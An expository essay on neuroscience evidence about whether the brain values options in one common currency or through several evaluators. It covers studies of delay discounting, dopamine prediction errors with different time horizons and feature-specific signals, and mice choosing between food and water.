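Hayden and Niv argue that the brain may usually choose without computing values. They use the economist Milton Friedman's example of expert billiards players, who make their shots as if they understood the geometry but need not know any. Likewise, someone whose choices fit a value function may not have one in their brain.

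Some of Hayden and Niv's evidence comes from an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, in which people learned about two pairs of options. One pair brought rewards and the other punishments, and each pair had a better and a worse option. Participants then chose between the worse option from the rewarding pair and the better option from the punishing pair. They tended to choose the one from the punishing pair, even though it sometimes punished them and the other sometimes rewarded them. Hayden and Niv conclude that people had learned which action to prefer in each situation, not what the options were worth.

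Another possible explanation is that people learned values relative to each pair's average. Suppose the rewarding options bring an average of 75 and 25 cents, and the punishing options cost an average of 25 and 75 cents. The pair averages are then +50 and −50 cents, so the worse rewarding option scores −25 and the better punishing option scores +25. An agent using these scores would prefer the punishing option, as the participants mistakenly did. The result is therefore strong evidence against one fixed scale for everything, but weaker evidence against the idea that people learn values at all.

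Sripada's reply to Hayden and Niv depends on distinguishing different uses of a common currency. An agent could use one to compare options at the moment of choice, which is what most researchers have looked for in recordings, or only during learning, as the actor-critic agent does.

Sripada also separates a currency for options from a currency for the systems that recommend them. Suppose one system in the brain plans ahead and values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while another relies on learned habits and recommends B without giving any numbers. These outputs have no common scale. But the brain could still score each system on how well its past recommendations worked out, how long it takes, and how much effort it needs, and then follow the system with the higher score.

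There is some evidence that people weigh the benefits of planning against the effort it takes. In experiments by Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman, people relied more on planning when accurate choices earned them more, but only in tasks where planning made them more accurate. If they had followed a simple rule such as "plan more when the stakes are high", they would have planned more in both kinds of task.

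These distinctions make the common-currency view more plausible but also harder to test with recordings. If a researcher finds no value signal when an animal chooses, the currency may still have operated during learning. If two systems share no scale, the animal may still use a common scale to choose between them. Sripada accepts that strong evidence that some kind of choice relies on fixed rules or bare rankings would refute the view for that kind of choice. This seems right, but the main tests will have to come from experiments on learning and strategy, because recordings from the OFC can't settle the matter.

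Sripada does not claim that a common currency implies a single goal. On his account, the brain may first value an option's attributes separately and then combine those values, so even the comparisons that Perkins and Rich found could feed into a common currency if the brain adds up their results. He also describes learning agents as having several "intrinsic aims," such as nourishment and safety, each with its own weight. Such an agent has a common currency by design, but whether it is also a coalition depends on whether each aim has its own evaluator.

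### Stimulating and damaging the frontal cortex

Interfering with a brain area can show whether its signals affect choices, which a correlation can't. Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues (2020) passed electric current through the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) of monkeys choosing between juices. A weak current raised the value of the juices on offer and shifted the monkeys' choices in a predictable direction. A stronger current disrupted their valuations and made their choices more variable. These results are evidence against the view that value signals in the OFC are merely a by-product of choosing.

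Applying a current to the total value signal does not help us count evaluators, however. If the current raises the reading for a slice of melon from 8 to 9, the effect on the choice is the same whether the 8 came from one evaluator or from two, one for hunger and one for thirst. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would have to change hunger's contribution without changing thirst's, which the current can't do because it acts only on the total.

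Damage to the human brain is less precise, since it often affects both the vmPFC and the OFC. Vaidya and Fellows report that patients with this kind of damage still reliably rated complicated things such as paintings, and that their choices between paintings were no more random than other people's. If the brain added up values in only one place, we might expect people with damage there to choose almost at random.

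The patients weighed some information differently from other people. When deciding which political candidates to vote for, they gave less weight to how competent the candidates looked, but about the same weight to how attractive they were. When judging paintings, they gave less weight to emotion and about the usual weight to visual balance.

Vaidya and Fellows suggest that the patients had trouble with qualities that depend on a combination of simpler features. You can't tell how sad a painting is from a face alone, because you also need to know what is happening around it. Vaidya and Fellows tested this with made-up objects. In a simplified version of the test, red round objects and blue square ones are worth 10, while red square objects and blue round ones are worth nothing. Each color and each shape is then worth 5 on average, so neither color nor shape alone helps you choose. Patients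 had trouble choosing when values depended on combinations like these, but they chose correctly when they could add up the values of the separate features.

The patients could still add attribute values, which fits poorly with the idea that adding them is the vmPFC's main job. Other parts of the brain may be able to add, or the patients may have compared one attribute at a time, which gives the same answer.

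Several studies have also found more preference cycles in patients with this damage. Vaidya and Fellows nevertheless conclude that people can form consistent preferences without this part of the brain. The damage presumably did not give the patients any new goals, so the extra cycles are another reason not to count an agent's goals by counting its inconsistencies. The patients may have had several evaluators all along, and the damage may have weakened whatever coordinated them, but noisier memory for earlier choices would have a similar effect.

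The patients' ratings of paintings could fit either a single goal or a coalition. One influence on their judgment weakened while another did not change, which appears to meet one of the criteria for a coalition. But a sense of emotion and a sense of balance could both be ways of estimating how much you will enjoy a painting, and a person who lost one would then judge paintings less well by the same standard. The studies did not test whether judgments from the two senses would still conflict if both were based on all the facts.

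## Delayed rewards and dopamine: one valuation system or several

In the 2000s, neuroscientists disagreed about whether the human brain values delayed money with one system or two. The dispute concerned a common inconsistency. Many people who would take $10 today over $11 tomorrow would also choose $11 in a year and a day over $10 in a year. An evaluator with a constant discount factor can't hold both preferences, because an extra day reduces a reward's value by the same proportion whenever that day comes.

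One explanation is that an impatient evaluator competes with a patient one, and usually wins only when money is available immediately. Another is that a single evaluator discounts *hyperbolically*, so that a reward R after a delay t is worth

V = R / (1 + kt)

where k measures how steeply the value falls. If k is 0.2 per day, $11 tomorrow is worth about $9.17 now, so $10 today wins. After a year, one more day hardly changes the denominator, so the $11 wins.

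### Separate systems for money today and money later

Samuel McClure and colleagues (2004) looked for two valuation systems in the brain. They used an economic formula in which a reward u is worth u if it comes now and βδᵗu if it comes after a delay t. δ is an ordinary discount factor, while β reduces the value of every delayed reward by the same proportion. If β is 0.7 and δ is 0.999 per day, $11 tomorrow is worth about $7.69, less than $10 today. If both rewards are pushed back a year, β applies to both and the $11 is worth more. They proposed that β and δ reflect different sets of brain areas.

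McClure and colleagues scanned the brains of fourteen people as they chose between a smaller amount of money and a larger amount paid at least two weeks later. The amounts ranged from $5 to $40, and the earlier payment came the same day, in two weeks or in a month. When one of the options was money that day, activity was higher in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex, the medial OFC and the posterior cingulate cortex (toward the back of the brain). The researchers called these the β areas.

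Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were about equally active at all delays. So were areas that process vision and movement, which every choice in the experiment required. To separate the two groups, the researchers compared easy choices with hard ones. Activity rose with difficulty in the lateral prefrontal and parietal areas but not in the visual and movement areas, so they counted only the first group as δ areas.

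McClure and colleagues then looked at choices that included money today. When people chose to wait, the δ areas were more active than the β areas. When people took the earlier money, the two were about equally active. The researchers saw this as a competition between an impatient system and a patient one.

### One signal at every delay

In *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, Kable and Glimcher (2007) found instead that activity in three of the β areas (the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate) followed the value each person placed on a delayed reward.

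A brain area that tracks hyperbolically discounted value will be more active when money is available today, even if it also tracks the value of later money. For someone whose discount rate k is 1/14 per day, $20 is worth $20 today but only $10 if it comes in two weeks. Glimcher, Kable and Louie (2007) therefore argued in *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity* that McClure's comparison could not identify an impatient system. Identifying one would require showing that an area discounts faster than the person does, or at least that different areas discount at different rates.

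McClure and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They estimated the value of each choice, removed its effect statistically and still found the β areas. But they assumed a constant discount rate of 7.5 percent a week, at which $20 loses about $2.90 of its value over the first two weeks and $2.50 over the next two. For the hyperbolic discounter with a k of 1/14, it loses $10 and then $3.33. A control that treats the two drops as nearly equal would not remove all of the extra value of immediate money, and the remainder would look like a special response to immediacy.

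Glimcher and colleagues ran the missing test on ten people, who each made 576 to 720 choices between $20 now and a larger amount six hours to six months later. They paid out a few randomly selected choices from each paid session, loading the money onto a debit card on the promised day. For each person, they worked out what amount at each of six delays was as good as $20 now, then fitted a discount curve to those amounts. Hyperbolas fitted better than exponential curves, and the discount rate k differed by more than a factor of ten between the most patient and most impulsive people.

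The researchers used each person's curve to predict that person's brain activity. Activity in all three areas followed the curve, and the researchers found no sign that discounting in any area was steeper or gentler than the person's own.

A second experiment, with new participants, added choices in which both payments came at least 60 days later. The β–δ formula predicts that people will be much more patient here, because β applies to both options and cancels out. Ordinary hyperbolic discounting also predicts more patience. For someone with a k of 1/30 per day, $20 now is as good as $40 in 30 days, but $20 in 60 days should be as good as only $26.67 in 90 days. People's discount curves were just as steep when measured from the 60-day point, so this person would still want $40. Kable and Glimcher (2010) proposed in *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making* that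 value falls hyperbolically from the soonest reward on offer, even if that reward is itself delayed.

They also found no system in their scans that responds only to immediate rewards. Activity in the three areas followed the value of both immediate and delayed rewards, and once they accounted for that value, activity didn't depend on whether the money was available immediately.

The behavioral result is less secure. Sharma and Khan (2021), in *Intertemporal preference reversals are associated with early activation of insula*, gave 24 people choices with and without an immediate option, keeping the gap between the payments the same. The immediate option made people significantly more impulsive, as both the β–δ formula and ordinary hyperbolic discounting predict. The results may differ because of how the two experiments presented the choices or who took part, but the disagreement means we can't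 treat the "as soon as possible" rule as a settled fact about people.

### What the single signal rules out

The scans are good evidence against the claim that the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate form a system that assigns value only, or mainly, to immediate rewards. They are also evidence against the claim that one of these areas discounts delayed rewards quickly and another slowly, although a small difference might not show up in a sample of ten people.

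Kable and Glimcher's results don't rule out several evaluators elsewhere in the brain. They describe the areas they studied as a "final common pathway" through which values guide choice, which is also a good description of a comparator. Evaluators with different discount factors could send their scores to this pathway, and the scanner would show only the total. It could also miss separate evaluators within the same area, because it averages over many cells.

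The scans also don't show what the lateral prefrontal cortex was doing when McClure's participants chose to wait. McClure and colleagues thought it might help people imagine future benefits, which would then compete better with immediate ones. If so, it would change the value of waiting without calculating a second value, and this could happen in an agent with a single goal too.

Psychologists still use the idea of two systems, usually in a form that these scans don't test. *Time Overestimation Devalues Future Rewards* (2026) explains impatience by contrasting intuitive, automatic processing with slower, deliberate processing. Two such processes could feed into one value signal.

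### A hyperbola made of exponentials

A group of evaluators that each discount exponentially can produce exactly the hyperbolic signal that Kable and Glimcher found. Suppose there is one evaluator for every discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and all have equal weight. Each values a reward of 1 after a delay t at γᵗ, and their average is

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1 / (1 + t)

This is a hyperbola with k equal to 1. At delays of 0, 1 and 4, the values are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Ten evaluators, with discount factors of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, are enough to approximate this curve, and their average at a delay of 4 is 0.198.

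The average falls quickly at first because impatient evaluators place little value on a reward after even a short delay. After that, most of the remaining value comes from patient evaluators, so the average falls more slowly. This is also why the group reverses its preferences, much as Pitis's procrastinator does. The group prefers a reward of 10 now to 15 one step later, which it values at only 7.5. When both rewards are four steps further away, it values them at 2 and 2.5, so it prefers the larger one.

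Hyperbolas with other values of k only need a different mix of evaluators. If the share of evaluators at each γ is proportional to γ raised to the power (1/k − 1), their average discount function is 1/(1 + kt). For k = 1/4, the shares are proportional to γ³, so evaluators with γ near 1 get the most weight. A tenfold difference in k between two people could therefore come from different mixes of evaluators.

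The "as soon as possible" rule also doesn't show whether the brain has one evaluator or many. For an exponential evaluator, the value of a later reward relative to a sooner one depends only on the gap between them. Suppose the comparator rescales every evaluator's scores so that the soonest reward counts as 1, then averages them. A reward that comes g later is then worth 1/(1 + g), whether the soonest reward is available now or in 60 days. There is no evidence that the brain rescales evaluators in this way, but if it did, people's choices would look the same as those of a single evaluator following the rule.

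Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built a learning agent from many "micro-agents." Each micro-agent has its own discount factor, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its own belief about the state of the world, value estimates and prediction error. The whole agent chooses an action by a vote in which every micro-agent contributes its expected value for each action with equal weight.

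This design is attractive partly because an agent can learn exponentially discounted values one step at a time, applying the same factor at each step. In hyperbolic discounting, the factor changes with the delay. With k equal to 1, a reward two steps away should be worth 1/3 of its immediate value, but applying the one-step discount of 1/2 twice gives 1/4. The micro-agents avoid this problem because each one discounts exponentially, and the hyperbolic curve appears only when their values are combined.

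Kurth-Nelson and Redish checked this with a test that psychologists use on animals. The simulated agent chose between two levers that gave rewards of different sizes after different delays, and the researchers adjusted one delay until the agent chose each lever equally often. If one reward is twice as big as the other, and the small reward's delay grows by one second, the large reward's delay must grow by one second to keep the balance for an exponential discounter and by two seconds for a hyperbolic discounter. The agent as a whole behaved like a hyperbolic discounter, although none of its parts did.

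The micro-agents all seek the same reward, but they disagree about whether it is worth waiting for because they have different discount factors. Better evidence would settle their disagreements about the state of the world, but it would not settle this one.

In standard learning experiments, the average of the micro-agents' prediction errors resembles recordings of dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal one another. But the simulated agent never calculates that average. Each micro-agent learns from its own error, and the researchers averaged the errors only to compare them with the recordings. Someone who recorded the average could easily and wrongly conclude that the agent learns from a single number.

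### Choosing between sequences of payments

A choice about a single delayed reward can't distinguish the micro-agents from a single evaluator that discounts hyperbolically, because both give the reward the same value. Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, tried to tell them apart using sequences of rewards. Micro-agents value a sequence by discounting each reward separately and adding the results. A single evaluator that learns hyperbolic values step by step is predicted to value the sequence at more than that sum, because rewards close together raise each other's value.

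Twenty-five people, nearly all of them students, made choices about imaginary money. In some blocks, the delayed option was three payments of $1,000, either one year or five years apart. In others, it was a single payment of $1,000 or $3,000. The first payment came after anything from 3 months to 7 years. In each block, the researchers adjusted an immediate amount over 14 choices to estimate what the delayed option was worth to that person. This gave them 28 values per person to compare with the models.

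The additive model fitted significantly better than the step-by-step model. When Zarr and colleagues simulated data from each model, with as much noise as in the real answers, their method identified the right model on average. But the noise was considerable, and the models missed people's values by an average of $272. The additive model also did not fit significantly better than plain exponential discounting, which fitted best for seven of the 25 people.

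Even a perfect fit would not have shown that people contain micro-agents. Instead of simulating micro-agents, Zarr and colleagues used a single formula that discounts each payment hyperbolically and adds the results, because it makes the same predictions as a simulation would and is easier to fit. A single evaluator could also follow that formula, so the experiment is evidence that people value payments separately, not that they have a separate evaluator for each discount factor. Zarr and colleagues also point out that averaging several hyperbolic discounters produces something close to a hyperbola, so even if an agent is known to be a group, its members need not be exponential discounters.

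### Dopamine signals with different time horizons

Researchers have used dopamine to argue in both directions. Cells in the midbrain send dopamine to many areas, especially the striatum, and their brief bursts of activity closely follow the prediction error of reinforcement learning:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here δ is the error (not the discount factor in McClure's formula), V(s) is the value of the state the animal has just left, and V(s′) the value of the state it has entered. In the classic account, the midbrain broadcasts this one number widely. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes the error response as rather stereotyped, varying between cells in only one parameter. One error implies one set of values and one discount factor, so it is natural to think the animal has a single standard.

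Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, found that the errors differ across the striatum. They used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in three parts of the rat striatum. In one experiment, five rats learned that different tones meant a sugar pellet would probably arrive in 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. Tones that signalled an earlier pellet caused a larger burst of dopamine in all three parts, but the burst shrank with delay fastest in the dorsolateral striatum (the upper, outer part) and slowest in the ventral striatum. The order was the same whether the researchers fitted exponential or hyperbolic curves.

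Another experiment measured how far back past rewards affected dopamine release in each area. Rats poked their noses into a port for pellets, and the chance of getting one changed without warning. When recent rewards had been plentiful, a new pellet was less surprising and caused a smaller burst of dopamine. The size of the burst depended mainly on very recent rewards in the dorsolateral striatum, but on a much longer history in the ventral striatum.

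Paul Masset and colleagues (2025) found a similar variety of time horizons among individual dopamine cells in mice. The rat results show different discount rates in different brain areas, which Glimcher and colleagues had asked for as evidence but not found in people. However, delays of a few seconds for a rat may have little in common with delays of months for a person. The rat results also fit poorly with McClure's account, because he and his colleagues had assigned the ventral striatum to the impatient system, and in the rats it was the most patient of the three areas.

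An agent with one reward can produce this whole pattern. Mohebi and colleagues built a neural network with three separate pools of units that received the same sights, sounds and rewards. Each pool learned its own values and had its own prediction error, and the only built-in difference that mattered was how quickly it discounted future rewards. With time constants of 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds, a pellet 3 seconds away kept about 22, 74 and 99.7 percent of its value. All three pools helped train the single part of the network that chose actions.

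The network also reproduced a less obvious result. The researchers had taught rats that one tone meant a 75 percent chance of a pellet, another a 25 percent chance and a third no chance. Dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum responded weakly to all the tones, presumably because even a pellet a few seconds away was too distant to matter much. Dopamine in the ventral striatum responded to all of them but distinguished them poorly, especially early in training. A long time horizon explains this poor discrimination. Trials came about 25 seconds apart and produced half a pellet each on average, so an evaluator with a 1,000-second horizon predicts about 20 pellets. The best and worst tones differ by only three quarters of a pellet, which is hard to detect against a total that large.

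The areas in the network differ only in how much weight they give to future rewards. That difference can make one area respond strongly to a tone that another almost ignores, which an observer might mistake for a difference in goals.

There may be a more direct way to measure an area's discount factor. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated cells in part of the ventral striatum and measured the dopamine response. A burst of stimulation acts like a sudden rise in value. During long stimulation, dopamine settled below its baseline, and it settled lower when the stimulation was stronger. The formula predicts both results. If the value stays at 10 and γ is 0.9, the error at every step is 9 − 10, or −1. The size of the dip relative to the initial rise therefore gives γ. Repeating this in several areas would show whether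 their circuits have different discount factors built in, without having to train the animal on tones or pellets.

### Errors that belong to features

Different dopamine cells also respond to different things, such as sights, positions and movements. Lee and colleagues (2024) explained this with "feature-specific prediction errors". In their model, each cell receives information about only some features of the animal's situation, so it calculates an error for those features alone.

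These errors can add up to exactly the error in the classic account. Suppose an agent's value is a sum of contributions from separate features, so that V = V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ. Give each of the n features an equal share of the reward, and let its error be

δᵢ = r/n + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

These errors add up to the ordinary error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), because the shares of the reward add up to r and the contributions add up to V. Suppose a mouse runs past a light toward a water spout and gets a reward of 1 on the way, with γ equal to 0.9.

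| Feature | Value before | Value after | Share of reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | −2.6 |
| Position | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| **Total** | **6** | **6** | **1** | **0.4** |

Cells that follow the light would fire less, while cells that follow position would fire more. Both errors are parts of one calculation about one reward, and the overall outcome is slightly better than expected, but the opposite changes in firing could look like disappointment in one part of the mouse and delight in another.

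Whether these parts amount to separate evaluators depends on how they learn. If every feature learns from the total error, the agent is the same as one with a single broadcast error. If each feature learns only from its own error, the agent is more like a set of subagents that each receive a share of the reward, and it can make lasting mistakes. For example, a light might always be on while a tone sounds on half the trials, with a reward of 1 when the tone sounds and 0 otherwise. An agent that uses the total error learns that the tone is worth 1 and the light 0. With separate errors, the prediction from the tone settles at 0.5, its half share of the reward, and the prediction from the light settles at 0.25, the average of its share. The agent then expects 0.75 with the tone and 0.25 without it, however long it trains. An animal that learned to expect nothing without the tone would be hard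 to explain with fully separate learning of this kind.

The feature-specific model has some independent support. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* found that dopamine cells projecting to the dorsomedial striatum carry signals specific to visual features. That part of the striatum receives input from the visual cortex and responds to sights before any training, so the model predicts visual responses in the dopamine cells connected to it. However, the dopamine cells might instead get their visual signals from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure involved in vision, in which case the responses would not be evidence for the model.

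Errors with different time horizons don't add up as neatly as errors for different features. Suppose two evaluators, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, have both fully learned to expect a reward of 1. Their combined value is 1.06 two steps before the reward, 1.4 one step before and 2 when it arrives. It is discounted to 70 percent one step before the reward, but only to about 76 percent of that one step earlier, so no single discount factor fits both steps. A recording of the total could therefore show that the agent isn't a single exponential discounter, although a single hyperbolic discounter would produce a similar pattern.

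### Several signals and one reward

The findings of Lee and colleagues count against the idea that all dopamine cells carry the same number. But in the feature-specific model, the separate errors are shares of a single error about a single reward, so they give no reason to believe in more than one objective. Hamidi and Deacon come close to treating this variety as evidence of several goals when they cite the work among the findings that support keeping an agent's objectives separate instead of collapsing them into one number.

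Time horizons are a harder case, because a forecast of how many pellets will arrive in the next few seconds doesn't conflict with a forecast for the next quarter of an hour. An agent with one goal could use the short forecast to correct a clumsy movement and the long one to decide whether to keep looking for food. Mohebi and colleagues suggest that the brain may use short and long forecasts in roughly this way, since the dorsolateral striatum deals mostly with quick movements and the ventral striatum with longer stretches of behavior.

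The forecasts can conflict if the agent uses them to score the same choice. An evaluator that looks 2 seconds ahead and one that looks 1,000 seconds ahead may rank waiting for a larger pellet differently, and more information won't resolve the difference. Pitis's theorem implies that adding their scores won't generally give preferences that stay consistent over time, even though both evaluators count the same pellets. We could say such an animal has one goal, food, and an unresolved conflict about how long to wait for it. If we include patience in the standard of success, we could also say that its evaluators have different standards.

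The dopamine recordings don't show which of these arrangements the brain has. Mohebi and colleagues leave open how the brain arbitrates between its predictions, and whether growing impatience as a reward approaches means that areas with shorter time horizons are taking control of behavior. An experimenter could test this by weakening the dopamine signal in one area while a rat chooses between a small pellet now and a large one later. If the areas compete to control the choice, weakening the dorsolateral signal should make the rat more patient, and weakening the ventral signal should make it less patient. But this result would concern only how long the rat will wait for food. To show that the areas have different goals, an experimenter would need evidence that different things act as rewards in each, for example that prediction errors at reward delivery depend on the rat's hunger in one area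 and on its thirst in another.

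## Experiments that change one need at a time

Hunger and thirst tend to rise and fall together. A mouse that has had no water eats less dry food, so it soon lacks both food and water. If its dopamine cells then respond more strongly to the sight of a water bottle, the cause may be thirst, hunger or restlessness. An experimenter who makes the mouse thirsty without changing its hunger can tell these causes apart.

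Changing one need also tests whether the value of things that satisfy the other changes. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and has all the water it needs. If it has separate hunger and thirst evaluators whose scores are added, making it thirsty should raise the value of water and leave the value of food unchanged. In Keramati and Gutkin's merged agent, a water shortage of 2 units cuts the value of a unit of food from 5 to 4.19. A change in food's value would therefore show that the needs interact somewhere. If food's value stayed the same, that would show that the needs add, but not that the evaluators are separate, because a single evaluator can also add needs.

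Withholding water affects an animal's blood and energy as well as its thirst, so neuroscientists often produce thirst directly in the brain. In *optogenetics*, they give chosen cells a gene for a light-sensitive protein and make those cells fire by shining light on them through a thin fiber. Some cells in the subfornical organ, a small structure deep in the brain, respond to dehydration, and stimulating them makes a mouse drink even if it has just drunk as much as it wanted. For hunger, the usual targets are the AgRP neurons of the hypothalamus, which become active when an animal goes without food.

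### Mice between food and water

Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, had mice that were both hungry and thirsty choose between food and water, as in the paradox of Buridan's ass. Each mouse sat with its head fixed in front of two equally close spouts, one for water and one for liquid food. One odor meant that both were available, and the mouse got whichever it licked first. Another odor, on a third of the trials, meant that neither was available. Each reward was only about 5 microliters, so the mice made hundreds of choices before they were full and no longer thirsty.

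The researchers salted the food so that it would do little for thirst. Salt could also push a mouse toward the water by making it thirstier, but how much a mouse ate in one run of choices was unrelated to how much it drank in the next.

In 22 sessions with 15 mice, Richman and colleagues found that mice in this position chose the same thing many times in a row and then suddenly switched. The lengths of these bouts fitted a constant 6 percent chance of ending after each choice, which makes the average bout about 16 choices long. The mice did not choose at random or satisfy one need completely before turning to the other. They also did not serve the greater need until the two were equal and then alternate regularly, which is roughly what the merged agent would do, since it gains most by reducing its largest deficit.

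The researchers measured a mouse's thirst at a given moment by counting how many more water rewards it took before it stopped for the day, and they measured hunger the same way. When the two needs were roughly balanced, mice repeated their last choice more than 90 percent of the time. Even when the other need was much greater, they generally repeated it more than 80 percent of the time. Thirstier mice chose water more often, but a mouse's last choice predicted its next one better than its needs did.

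That comparison slightly favors the last choice over the needs, because the last choice is known exactly and thirst is only estimated. A mouse that stopped early because it was tired would look less thirsty than it was. But poor measurement can't easily explain the sudden switches, since one tiny drop hardly changes either need.

Richman and colleagues then stimulated the thirst neurons for 10 seconds at a time in two mice that had eaten and drunk their fill and two that were hungry but not thirsty. The full mice, which had been ignoring the odor, often began to choose water, and the hungry mice often switched from food to water. At other times the stimulation had no visible effect. Once a mouse started choosing water, it tended to keep doing so, and water choices continued for at least 10 seconds after the stimulation ended.

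### A goal state spread across the brain

In seven mice, the researchers also recorded from hundreds of neurons at once, in areas from the frontal cortex to the hypothalamus and midbrain. They looked at the second before each odor, when the mouse could not know which odor was coming or exactly when. About 20 percent of the neurons already carried information about what the mouse would choose. Their activity predicted the choice equally well after trials with no reward, so they were not just registering the last thing the mouse had swallowed. Small movements of the mouse's face and body also predicted its choice, but less well than the neurons did.

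Richman and colleagues compared the average brain activity before water choices with the average before food choices, which let them place the mouse's brain activity at any moment on a line from "food" to "water." They call this line the goal dimension. The position on it is one number for the whole animal, and it behaves more like a record of what the mouse is currently set on doing than like the value of water minus the value of food. It stayed much the same through a bout, while the mouse's needs slowly changed, and crossed over quickly when the mouse switched between food and water. Someone who found this number without knowing about the experiment might still take it for the difference in value.

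In a final experiment, the researchers removed the spouts and odors, so the mice had nothing to choose, and stimulated the thirst neurons. On average, activity moved toward the water end of the line, then drifted back slowly after the stimulation ended. It did not move along a similar line that separated the two odors. As with the choices, some bursts of stimulation shifted the brain's state and others had no obvious effect. The experiment included only two mice and 61 bursts in total, but it links thirst to the goal state without drinking as a confounding factor.

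### The energy-landscape model

Richman and colleagues explain the bouts with a model borrowed from physics, in which the brain's state moves like a ball on a landscape with three wells. One well stands for seeking water, one for seeking food and one for doing neither. The height of the landscape at a state x is

U(x) = −log[ s·T·w(x) + s·H·f(x) + o(x) ]

where T is thirst, H is hunger, and w, f and o are bell-shaped curves centered on the three wells. The number s sets how much thirst and hunger count compared with everything else the mouse might do. At each small step of time Δt, the ball rolls a little way downhill and also gets a random push:

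x(t + Δt) = x(t) − g · slope · Δt + n · √Δt · noise

Here g is the strength of the downhill pull and n is the size of the random pushes. When the odor arrives, the mouse chooses according to which zone the ball is in. Drinking then reduces T after a delay, and the water well becomes shallower.

If T goes up while H stays the same in this model, the water well deepens, the ridge between water and food gets lower, and the food well hardly changes. A ball in the food well is then more likely to cross, but thirst never determines the action by itself. Whether the ball crosses in any given 10 seconds depends on the random pushes, which is why the same stimulation sometimes works and sometimes doesn't.

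The model also predicts that a mouse kept waiting should be likelier to change its mind, even if its needs stay the same. If the ball crosses in either direction at a rate of ω per second, the chance that it is in its original well after t seconds is

½ + ½ · e^(−2ωt)

With ω at 0.005, this is 95 percent after 10 seconds and 87 percent after 30. Richman and colleagues could test the prediction because the number of no-reward trials between choices varied at random. Mice switched more often after longer waits, but the model fit the data fairly loosely (R² of 0.41, where 1 would be perfect).

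The model's predictions about neurons are more impressive, because the researchers had set g, n and s using only the mice's choices. The model implies that the ball should often be near the ridge just before a switch. In the recordings from those trials, activity in the second before the odor predicted the coming choice less accurately, and activity near the middle of the line predicted an upcoming switch.

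The match with the stimulation experiments is weaker evidence. To get it, the researchers multiplied g by 3.3, which they chose because it fitted those results best, though they report a similar pattern without the multiplication. They also tested a rival model, in which an outside signal pushes the ball from one well to the other, and found that it fitted the recordings less well. But every push in that model was strong enough to cause a switch, and they acknowledge that the two models would be harder to tell apart if the pushes varied in strength.

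### A single goal with a cost of switching

These results look as if several drives take turns controlling the animal. The brain senses thirst and hunger separately, and both act on one shared state that commits the whole animal to seeking food or water. An agent with one goal could also behave this way if it lost something, such as time or energy, each time it switched activities.

Suppose a mouse values water at its current thirst and food at its current hunger, and subtracts a penalty of 4 from whichever it did not choose last time. Both needs start at 20, and each reward lowers one of them by 1. If the mouse starts with water, it drinks five times, eats ten times, drinks ten times and so on. These bouts are far too regular, but they become irregular if the choices are partly random, with the odds of repeating a choice growing exponentially with that choice's advantage in value. When the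 needs are balanced, a switching penalty of 2.7 times the scale of the randomness gives odds of about 15 to 1. The mouse then repeats itself 94 percent of the time, in irregular bouts averaging about 16 choices, as the real mice did. This hypothetical mouse's only goal is to satisfy its needs with as little switching as possible.

The simple version of this account, in which the randomness arises separately at each choice, implies that a longer wait should make no difference and that activity before the odor should not predict a coming switch. Other evidence contradicts both. The experiment without spouts is even harder to explain this way, because stimulation moved the goal state toward water and the effect outlasted the light, although the mouse had made no choice it could be reluctant to change.

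A more elaborate single-goal account is still possible. The mouse might continually reconsider its plan, with random fluctuations that build up over several seconds, and be reluctant to abandon a plan even before acting on it. The thirst signal might also fade slowly after the light goes off. Such a mouse would be very hard to distinguish from the ball on the landscape, and the landscape is itself one function of both needs.

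A single-goal animal would have good reasons for this reluctance to switch. In the laboratory the two spouts were equally close, so switching took almost no effort, but a wild mouse may have to cross open ground between its food and its water. Going back and forth after every mouthful would be dangerous. We therefore learn a good deal from Richman and colleagues' experiments about how the brain settles a conflict between needs, but rather little about whether it judges the outcome by one standard or two.

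### Dopamine signals that depend on the need

Separate learning would be stronger evidence of separate evaluators, since a merged agent has only one prediction error. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of separate learning in dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain. When thirsty mice drank, 22 percent of these neurons responded during licking. A second wave, involving 39 percent of the neurons, began about 10 minutes after the mice started drinking, when the bottle was gone and the water was reaching their blood.

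Pumping water straight into the stomach produced the same delayed response, so the response did not depend on taste or swallowing. Salty water strong enough to dehydrate the mice reduced the neurons' activity instead. Liquid food in the stomach also activated some dopamine neurons, but a neuron's response to food did not predict its response to water at the same stage of digestion. Of the brain areas measured, food in the gut raised dopamine only in the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning about nutrients, while water in the gut raised it in several.

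To test whether mice learn from the delayed signal, Grove and colleagues gave them two flavored drinks. A pump put water into the stomach with each lick of one drink and salt solution with each lick of the other. The mice could not tell from the flavors which drink would relieve their thirst, but after a few days of training they strongly preferred the one paired with water. In another version, the researchers let mice drink for only 10 minutes and silenced the dopamine neurons for the next 50, and these mice learned no preference.

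Dopamine activity after a drink is necessary for learning what the drink did for the body, and some of the neurons involved respond to water but not to food. This comes close to showing that thirst has its own teaching signal, but the experiment silenced dopamine neurons of every kind. A better test would silence only the water-tracking neurons and see whether the mice could still learn which flavors are nourishing. Even if they could, the separate errors might still be shares of one total, as in the feature-specific model.

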